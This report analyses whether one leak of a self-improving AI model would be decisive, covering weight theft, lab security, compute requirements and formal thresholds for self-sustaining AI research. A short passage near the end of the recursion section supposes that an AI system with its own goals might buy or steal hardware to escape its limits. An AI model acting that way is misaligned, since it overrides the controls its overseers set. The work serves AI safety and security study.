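# Would one leak of a self-improving AI be decisive? Capability thresholds, model theft and the strategy of withholding

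## The argument that one leak would be decisive

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea began as speculation in the 1960s, and the leading AI companies now aim to automate much of their own research. A company that fears what others might do with a powerful model can withhold it, either by keeping it private or by limiting it to selected users. Some people argue that withholding stops working once an AI system can drive its own improvement, because a single stolen or leaked copy would then settle the outcome.

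The outcome in question is an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on the software-driven version, in which the gains come entirely from better algorithms, data and code. A company can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. They judged that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. The argument therefore concerns a kind of system that, as far as they could tell, nobody had yet built.

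### What there is to steal

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes them as massive matrices that are usually stored in specialised data centres and sometimes on researchers' own machines. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training sets these numbers. A program runs the model on an enormous number of examples or practice tasks, measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. One large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Running the finished model is called inference. The hardware passes a request through the weights, which no longer change, and produces an answer piece by piece. Both activities use compute, meaning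 computing hardware and its use. Developers need training compute for large runs, inference compute to run finished models, and experimental compute to test ideas before they commit to a large run.

Nearly all the expense of developing a model goes into finding its weights. Once a developer has them, copying them costs no more than copying any other file of that size. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection would move it in about four and a half hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasizes this in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he compares the theft of a model to the Nazis receiving an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison slightly overstates what the thief gains, because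 weights, unlike a finished bomb, are useless without a data centre that has enough chips to run them.

A leak here means any transfer of a model or its key knowledge out of the developer's control, whether by theft, by accident, through an insider or by the model's own action.

### The premises

In full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Past some level of ability, an AI system can drive its own improvement. It produces a better system, that system produces a better one still, and progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or more hardware.
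2. The power to do this lies in something that people can copy.
3. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out.
4. Whoever holds the copy has the means to run the improvement loop.
5. The result outruns what anybody else can do to stop it or match it.

The conclusion is that withholding works only if secrecy never fails.

The first premise is that there is a threshold beyond which the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds systems that enlarge it further. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends, roughly, on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

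The weights are the obvious candidate for the second premise, but they may not be enough. Aschenbrenner concedes that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have done little for China without the recipe behind it. He thinks the recipe, which he calls algorithmic secrets, may be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger or more, and people can carry much of it in their heads. *Why Release a Large Language Model*, in which the volunteer research group EleutherAI defends its plan to build an open equivalent of the earlier GPT-3, goes further. It argues that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, though the group would have held back a vastly larger model. If the power lies partly in ideas, secrecy has to cover conversations and publications as well as files, which makes the argument's conclusion harder to avoid.

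The least contested step is that nobody can recall a leaked copy. A developer can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it cannot disable a copy on somebody else's machines. If a thief promises to delete the file, nobody can check that no duplicate remains.

The fourth premise depends on much more. A thief gets the trained model but not the compute used to train it. To run the loop, the thief needs inference compute to run the model as a researcher, experimental compute to test its ideas, and training compute to build its successor. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present hardware could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, once systems reach expert level with running costs like today's. By the same arithmetic, a thief with a thousandth of that hardware would get the equivalent of thousands. That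 workforce would still be comparable in size to a leading AI company's, but it would be competing with millions, and running it would leave no hardware for experiments.

The fifth premise contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. Somebody else would need a comparable system to match a runaway system, but to stop it they would need to find it and shut it down, or at least limit what it does. The developer is a possible counterexample to both claims because it still has the original system.

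Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the developer is withholding the model to keep it from others permanently. That goal is very hard to meet. If, for illustration, the chance of a leak were 10% a year, the chance of no leak would be about 59% over five years and about 35% over ten. Those chances would be lower still if several developers had similar models. But a developer may withhold a model only to gain time, for instance to repair the software flaws the model can find, and a leak after the repairs would not undo them.

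### Three senses of "decisive"

People who call a leak decisive may mean quite different things, and the premises they need differ accordingly.

A leak can be decisive for the withholding strategy because it can end secrecy permanently. Suppose a company withholds a model because it is very good at breaking into computers, and a contractor posts the weights on a file-sharing network. Even if the company has already warned everyone at risk and nobody is harmed, it can no longer withhold that model. This claim depends only on the premises that people can copy the model and that nobody can recall the copies, so it applies equally to a model that cannot improve itself. The loss of secrecy can also be partial. An intelligence service that steals the weights has every reason to keep them from third parties, and if it does, the company loses control over one holder while most of the world still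 has no access.

A leak can be decisive for competition if it erases the developer's lead. If a company is a year ahead of its rival and the rival copies the model that does the company's research, both then have the same automated researcher. The first and fourth premises matter a great deal here, because a stolen model that cannot improve itself loses value as the developer moves on, while one that can do research will keep producing advances if it has enough compute.

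However, a developer that loses its lead to a theft could still win the race. If the model can drive its own improvement for the thief, it can also do so for the developer, who usually has more hardware and people who already know how to use the model. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. A thief who spends three months getting a stolen model to work could therefore end up further behind in ability than it would at an ordinary pace of progress. To overtake the developer, the thief needs some other advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that China might have two, because it could build computing clusters faster than the United States and might take fewer precautions.

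In the third sense, which concerns safety, a leak is decisive if a dangerous system runs and nobody can stop it. A small group might strip the safeguards from a stolen model, set it to improving itself and lose control of the result. This version draws on all five premises, except that a model that is already dangerous when it leaks does not need to improve first. It also depends on the claim that nobody can stop the system, and having an equally good model may not help the defenders much. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in computer security, where both move at the speed of AI. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

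| Premise | Secrecy lost for good | Developer's lead lost | Dangerous system nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system can drive its own improvement | No | Yes, for a lasting effect | Yes, unless it is already dangerous |
| 2. People can copy what gives it that power | Yes, for the model itself | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Nobody can recall a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The holder can run the loop | No | Yes | Yes, unless it is already dangerous |
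| 5. Nobody can stop or match the result | No | Only if the thief is to win outright | Yes, the "stop" half |

### Where the argument comes from

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the first premise, by far the oldest, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A book excerpt on the reading site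 Bookmate includes this condition, which other quotations omit.

Good assumed more than the single-leak argument requires, since his machine outperforms people at everything and the first premise is only about ability at AI research. He also had no interest in withholding. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned Good's machine into something closer to a program that someone might steal. In a mailing-list post of November 1999, *Re: AI*, he took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits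 of the available hardware or becomes able to invent nanotechnology. The hardware limit means that even the original seed could grow only as far as its holder's machines allowed.

At first Yudkowsky wanted to develop the core of such a system in the open. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposes an open-source AI architecture, on the grounds that no single project could afford to build a mind alone. A later note in the same document drops the idea in favour of a private research team. The main reason given is that better understanding might make a seed AI cheaper to build, and the note does not cite fear of leaks. The plan also describes three possibilities for hardware, which a thief would face too: adequate machines might already be in the institute's basement, the institute might rent them for a few days for a couple of million dollars, or they might not exist yet, in which case the project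 would have to wait.

The fifth premise had also appeared by 2001. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treats as the default a single seed AI that quickly becomes superintelligent and holds, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power" over the world. It also advises designers to plan for a world of many AIs in which one hostile system, possibly among millions, can do severe damage. This is an early form of the safety sense of "decisive", though Yudkowsky was concerned with how to design the first system, not with who might copy it.

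Secrecy became an explicit requirement later. Yudkowsky drafted *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more. In the discussion below the post, his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted the strategy MIRI had shared in 2017. In it, MIRI called for a project with strong operational security, "research closure" (keeping its findings to itself), trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, and a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. Secrecy would protect the project's lead, which would give it time to work on safety. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a forum post, argued that states would increasingly target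 organisations developing AGI.

Yudkowsky estimated that such a lead would be short. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He argues that restraint by the strongest actors only delays this unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he puts the gap at "3 months or 2 years". He gives no calculation for either estimate, and a range that wide amounts to an intuition about how fast knowledge spreads.

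If he is right, the single-leak argument loses some of its force, because rivals will develop the capability without stealing anything. A leak 18 months into a two-year lead would shorten that lead by six months. Those could be the most valuable six months if an explosion is under way, and a leak on the first day would eliminate the whole lead. Still, on this view withholding works only for a limited time, even if nothing leaks. *AGI Ruin* also explains why the safety version of the argument worries people so much. Yudkowsky holds that developers must get a dangerously capable system right on the "first critical try", since a failure that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. After a leak, the thieves might be the ones who make that try.

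Aschenbrenner comes nearest to stating the single-leak argument. He says he is kept up at night by the prospect of China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher on the cusp of an intelligence explosion. The thief could start its own explosion at once, even from far behind, and any American lead would vanish. He adds that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety work, while one or two months leaves none. The leak would therefore be decisive in the competition sense, with consequences for safety. He supports the fourth premise for China by pointing to its capacity to build, but when he warns that terrorists and small rogue states could steal superintelligence too, he does not say where they would get the hardware to improve it further. He does not conclude that withholding is hopeless. He wants laboratories to tighten security immediately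 and thinks the most valuable secrets can be defended with government help.

No published text seems to make the whole argument from self-improvement to the conclusion that secrecy must never fail. The five premises are a reconstruction that begins with Good's intelligence explosion and ends with Aschenbrenner's discussion of a stolen model file.

The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. The first premise and much of the fifth raise questions of theory: whether an improvement loop can sustain itself, and how fast it would outpace everyone outside it. How close existing systems are to a self-sustaining loop, and how much compute a holder would need under the fourth premise, are questions of measurement. The second and third premises and the practical half of the fifth raise questions of security: what can get out, who can take it, and whether anyone could find and shut down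 a copy that is already running.

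## The condition under which AI improvement sustains itself

The first premise of the single-leak argument is that AI progress can keep speeding itself up. This holds only if AI systems get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Researchers have expressed this condition in several ways, and the simplest comes from nuclear physics.

### A chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the problem by describing the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team set off in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons that can split further atoms. How the reaction proceeds depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms.

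The same arithmetic applies if k stands for the average number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI system makes possible. Suppose k is 0.9. One improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, approaches 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and the process dies out. If k is 1.1, the terms grow, and the total passes 10 at the eighth term and 1,000 at the 49th, and keeps increasing without limit.

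Fermi's team raised k above 1 in a large pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Adding uranium raised k because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. A rod that absorbed neutrons held the reaction back. Each time the team pulled the rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then steadied. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

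Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple starting case and says he is not arguing by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the reaction sustain itself, but nobody understands AI research that well. Yudkowsky therefore describes what the world might look like for different values of k. A k well below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle", which would happen if equal steps in ability took exponentially more computing, so that an amount of work w produced a gain of only log(w). With w at one million, the first round would yield about 13.8 units, and reinvesting them would add about 0.00001. A k slightly above 1 would resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they produce.

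Yudkowsky presents an argument from human evolution for a k far above 1. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that large gains in intelligence need not become exponentially harder. Humans also could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could. Yudkowsky admits that this account of evolution is extremely oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection produces improvements in a very different way from a research laboratory.

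AI improvement sustains itself only if each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with investing. A person who buys a $100 bond every year has no strong feedback loop, because a $10,000 windfall would not change how much they invest, but a person who invests half of any money they receive does have one. By the same reasoning, a model that makes a company's training code 20% faster produces a one-off gain unless the company uses the time saved to find another gain, and then repeats the process.

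Because k combines everything that affects research into one number, it doesn't show why that number changes. If k falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the cause could be that AI systems have become less useful or that the easy ideas have run out.

### Effort against difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his equation as:

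rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

An AI system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. While people do all the work, optimization power grows only as fast as they add staff and money. Once the system does a large share of the work, its own intelligence adds to optimization power, so each improvement contributes to the next.

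Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows by the same amount every year, so the percentage falls. The percentage rises only if recalcitrance falls. This condition may be less demanding than it sounds, depending on the units used to measure intelligence, because one more "unit" is a small step for a system that already has a thousand.

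The equation's units are undefined, which is a serious gap. Ord illustrates the problem with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that AI progress is "speeding up" means little without specifying the measure.

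### The economists' version

Economists mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, which has natural units: a method that needs half the computing for the same result is twice as efficient. Chan and colleagues start from an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling it makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8), because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another.

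The exponent β (beta) describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate, the percentage gained per year:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The growth rate is again effort divided by difficulty. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate a fixed group of researchers can achieve. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts it by about 29%. So as long as β is positive, the percentage growth rate a fixed workforce can achieve falls as the software improves.

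Full automation changes this because the workforce is no longer fixed. Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which better software enlarges it. Software that needs half the computing to run lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Software that needs half the computing to train allows a more capable system on the same hardware, so the researchers get better instead of more numerous. In the second case Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and they admit that this may be questionable. In both cases E = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the hardware. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

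growth rate = (cA)^λ / A^β = c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The growth rate rises when r is above 1, stays constant when r is exactly 1, and falls when r is below 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.6. Each time the software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, while the greater difficulty multiplies it by 0.71. The growth rate therefore rises by 23%, and the next doubling takes less time. If β is instead 1.2, r is about 0.67. The workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, but the difficulty multiplies it by 0.44, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by 24%.

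In that last case the software keeps improving forever, at least in theory, although a chain reaction with k = 0.9 stops at a total of ten. The two descriptions are compatible because the chain reaction covers only the consequences of one improvement, which die out, while the economists' equation covers the whole research effort, which keeps producing new improvements even as the consequences of each one fade.

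Papers define r differently. Ord writes the speed of improvement as proportional to A^r, which makes r the exponent 1 + λ − β. From here on, this report uses r for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. In the example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6.

The ratio r shows whether progress accelerates, but two research programmes with the same r can accelerate quite differently. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.6, but each doubling now raises the growth rate by only 11%.

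The derivation ignores shortages of compute and data and assumes that AI systems do all the research. Ord adds that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because it shows AI labour becoming more plentiful but doesn't directly show AI systems becoming smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that was more productive.

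### Research that people and AI systems share

People still do part of AI research, so a condition that applies only after full automation is of limited use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

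They use elasticity, the percentage change in a result when one input rises by 1%. If 1% more capable AI systems make algorithms improve 0.3% faster, the elasticity is 0.3. When one effect feeds into another, their elasticities multiply. If 1% more efficient algorithms also raise AI capability by 2%, the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

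Cunningham and colleagues call that chain the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. In a second, direct loop, the existing stock of algorithms makes new ones easier or harder to find, regardless of who is looking. Acceleration is self-sustaining when the elasticities of all the loops add up to more than 1.

The threshold is 1 because algorithms that become 1% more efficient must then improve 1% faster in absolute terms to keep the same percentage growth. If the direct loop has an elasticity of 0.2 and the core loop 0.6, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI systems then become more useful as researchers, so that 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.5% instead of 0.3%, the core loop rises to 1.0 and the total to 1.2. Growth then accelerates, even though people may still be doing much of the work.

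The direct loop is not strong enough to sustain acceleration alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms have not found self-sustaining acceleration without additional loops. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, AI's contribution to research has to make up the difference.

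Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio λ/β as before;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

In the fully automated case that Chan and colleagues describe, research effort rises in step with software quality, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r remains. When AI systems contribute less, r must be higher. If the last two terms multiply to 0.5, for example, r must exceed 2. This form also works with any scale for measuring AI capability, because changing the scale moves the last two terms in opposite directions and leaves their product unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues later use it to judge how close existing systems are to meeting the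 condition.

On this account, Good was too confident when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design better machines. Even if such a machine took over all AI research, progress could slow down because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the machine's ability to find them.

An extended version of the model adds economic loops, in which more capable AI systems earn more money, which pays for more compute and data, which produce more capable systems. These loops add to the total, so a company could satisfy the condition even if its software loop alone falls short. The acceleration would then be only partly software-driven and would have to wait for new hardware. The model can describe a whole economy or the revenue of a single firm.

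### What gets lost on the way to the next model

An AI system may have an excellent idea that never reaches its successor, because nobody has time to test it or because it fails when engineers combine it with other changes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds these losses into the condition. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI improvements:

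R_AI = χa / σ

Burtsev measures capability by how few resources a system needs to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Recursive gain, a, measures how much an increase in AI research capability would raise later research productivity without obstacles. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that potential gain that remains after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Frontier hardening, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability advances.

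Operational closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory where people review every change can have high closure if they review quickly and let good ideas through, while a fully autonomous system can have low closure if most of its proposals fail their tests or if nobody can run them safely. Closure can also fall as research speeds up, because reviewers and test hardware that can handle ten proposals a day may not be able to handle a thousand.

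If one of two identical laboratories gets a small extra improvement by luck, its advantage shrinks over successive development cycles when R_AI is below 1 and grows when R_AI is above 1. Both laboratories continue to make progress in either case. With an a of 3 and a σ of 2, a laboratory that passes on half the potential gain has an R_AI of 0.75. If it improves its procedures to pass on 80%, R_AI rises to 1.2, although the AI model itself is no better.

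In Burtsev's basic model, the pace of research has no effect on R_AI. More money, staff or compute speeds up the feedback, but it also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the two effects cancel. A laboratory can therefore advance very quickly while R_AI is below 1, or barely faster than usual when R_AI has just passed 1. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds another reason outsiders might miss the early stages. A project that improves itself might need few outside inputs, so it would leave few signs such as large purchases.

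### One condition in several forms

The later versions agree exactly where their assumptions overlap. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, full automation gives the direct loop an elasticity of 1 − β and the core loop an elasticity of λ. Their sum exceeds 1 if and only if λ > β, which is the condition r > 1. Burtsev's formula gives the same result if A is measured on a logarithmic scale and nothing is lost. In that case, a becomes λ, σ becomes β, and R_AI becomes λ/β.

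| Version | Feedback | Growing difficulty | Growth sustains itself when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction (Yudkowsky) | Further improvements from each improvement | Hidden inside k | k > 1 |
| Bostrom's equation | Optimization power that rises with intelligence | Recalcitrance | Optimization power outgrows recalcitrance × intelligence |
| Full automation (Chan and colleagues) | λ | β | r = λ/β > 1 |
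| Partial automation (Cunningham and colleagues) | The core loop | A direct loop weaker than 1 | The loops add up to more than 1 |
| Research with losses (Burtsev) | χa | σ | R_AI = χa/σ > 1 |

Most of the formulas come from the same family of growth models, so their agreement is not evidence that AI research follows them. But they do narrow the dispute between people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a fizzle. The two sides must disagree about how much AI systems help with research, how much of that help translates into faster progress, or how fast the remaining problems get harder.

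Passing 1 also does not guarantee that AI improvement will keep sustaining itself. All these quantities can change as research proceeds, and Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as AI progress approaches physical and computational limits. Ord objects more generally that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth will explode, because that depends on how the feedback behaves over the whole range still to come. He treats an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any definite date, as it would if the speed of improvement were proportional to A × log(A).

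### The threshold belongs to a research system

In Fermi's pile, k was a property of the whole arrangement. A uranium brick behaved the same way on a shelf as in the pile, but only in the pile could it help sustain a reaction. Burtsev similarly argues that the threshold for AI belongs to a research system, which includes the models, the compute, the people, and the procedures for testing ideas and building them into the next model. The threshold need not coincide with any particular level of model ability.

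Burtsev's simulations show that a system can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold of R_AI = 1. On their capability scale, current systems are at 0, artificial general intelligence is at 0.5, superintelligence is at 0.8 and the limit of the current research approach is at 1. In one simulation the recursive gain is low, and the system passes both milestones without R_AI ever reaching 1. In another the gain is six times higher, and R_AI rises above 1 at a capability of about 0.11 but drops back below it at about 0.30, well before general intelligence. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so they do not predict where a real threshold would lie.

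Whether AI improvement sustains itself depends on the kind of ability as well as the amount. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for algorithmic improvement to sustain itself. The self-improvement loop might therefore accelerate even if the system is excellent at speeding up training code but poor at most office work. Excellent performance in law and medicine might contribute nothing to the loop.

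The relevant system also depends on which feedback loop drives the improvement. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, through chip technology and through chip production. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the feedback ran through chip technology, it would involve the semiconductor industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which a thief could not steal by copying files.

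The first two premises of the single-leak argument therefore need rewording. Strictly, a research system drives its own improvement, and the weights are one part of that system. Suppose a developer has an a of 3, a σ of 2 and a closure of 0.8. Its R_AI is 1.2, so its improvement sustains itself. A thief who copies the weights but has clumsy testing procedures and a closure of 0.4 has an R_AI of only 0.6, so improvement fades even though the model is the same.

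The difference can also favour the thief. If the developer's closure is 0.6, its R_AI is 0.9, and it might conclude in good faith that its model is on the safe side of the threshold. A rival with better procedures could steal that model and reach an R_AI of 1.2. A leak of procedures alone might be enough for a rival that already has a comparable model. Because procedures improve, a model that cannot sustain a loop when it is stolen might be able to do so a year later with the same weights.

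In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, a shortage of compute slows growth but does not affect whether the condition r > 1 is met, because hardware appears only in the constant c. A thief with a thousandth of the developer's hardware would have the same r. But with λ at 0.8, the thief's growth rate would be about 250 times lower at the same level of software, so progress that took the developer a day would take the thief more than eight months. The thief may do even worse than this, because the equation ignores the compute that experiments need. Burtsev notes that more compute can raise operational closure and recursive gain, which suggests that a thief without enough hardware to test ideas might not reach the threshold.

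The boundary of a research system can change, however. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system with goals of its own might look for ways around whatever limits it, and might buy or steal access to more hardware, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out. A stolen model that could do this would not be limited to the hardware the thief already owned.

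## Whether the threshold is a sharp level of ability

A stolen copy is worth most if the ability to self-improve arrives suddenly, in one system, while every rival still lacks it. If that ability builds up gradually across the industry, the thief gets little that rivals don't already have. The formulas for self-sustaining growth are compatible with either case. They give an exact threshold, but growth changes smoothly around it. In the economists' model with λ at 0.8, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate by about 3% if β is 0.84 and raises it by about 3% if β is 0.76. Nobody could tell the two research programmes apart until software quality had doubled many times. People who expect a sudden change therefore need some further reason to think that the feedback will climb quickly from well below the threshold to well above it.

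### Brains and missing parts

Much of Yudkowsky's case comes from the evolution of the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, and human brains are only about four times as large, yet humans have landed on the Moon. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. He also argues that extra thinking remained useful, because our ancestors' brains grew even though the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been thinking as well as they needed to, a more efficient brain could have done the same work at a smaller size.

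Yudkowsky infers from this that the outcome is "bottleneck or breakthrough". Natural selection applied roughly steady pressure to brains from outside, but a self-improving AI system supplies its own. A weak system finds only trivial improvements and gets stuck, while a stronger one finds improvements that help it find more, so it speeds up. Systems in between would make slow, steady progress, but he thinks this range could be narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards the explosive side.

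He is much less sure where the border lies. He guesses that it is somewhere between a program that makes other programs run faster and a machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at high speed in many copies, but he says this guess rests mostly on ignorance. An AI that reached human level would not necessarily have crossed the border. The AI researcher J. S. Hall points out that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can build another equal, but it does not follow that either of them can improve without limit.

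Yudkowsky discusses at length a weakness in the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and have language, so their discoveries accumulate. If most of the human advantage came from first acquiring this ability to accumulate discoveries, AI systems cannot gain as much by acquiring it again. He answers that humans may be only barely able to accumulate discoveries, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, as AI systems could. He then admits that going from no accumulation to a little might be worth more than all later improvements, though the large gains that followed the printing press are evidence against this.

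*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) raises a more damaging objection. Natural selection did not favor chimpanzees for being good at science or technology, so it could easily have missed a small change with enormous benefits for those abilities. AI companies are trying to make models useful for research, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy improvement for long.

Another argument for a sudden threshold is that some abilities may be worth little without all the others. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, because science needs both accumulated knowledge and minds able to use it. Suppose a research project has five stages and an AI system succeeds at each one half the time. It would complete the whole project alone about 3% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would complete 59% of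 projects, so less than doubling the success rate at each stage raises the completion rate nearly twentyfold.

That calculation assumes that nobody helps the AI system. In a company, a person can do whatever the system cannot. If the system did four of five equally long stages instantly, the project would go five times as fast, so an incomplete system would already be valuable, and its owner would expect the rest to follow. Yudkowsky's narrow border has the same limitation, since it describes a mind that improves itself without outside help. The last stage still matters more than the earlier ones, because automating 80% of the work speeds it up at most fivefold and automating 99% at most a hundredfold, while automating all of it removes the limit set by human working time.

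Fermi's pile shows another way a smooth change can have a sudden effect. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. The immediate neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, just below the 1 needed to sustain the reaction, so the reaction depended on the delayed ones and grew slowly. If k had been 0.6% higher, the immediate neutrons would have sustained the reaction by themselves, and it would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The equivalent for AI is a system that can keep improving without waiting for slow inputs such as new chip factories. This comparison supports the sudden view better than the chimpanzee one does, because it doesn't require a large jump in ability. The fast loop of improvement only has to become strong enough to continue without the slow inputs.

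### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later republished in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its other tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools often improve one another, but the gains usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three bursts of such mutual improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

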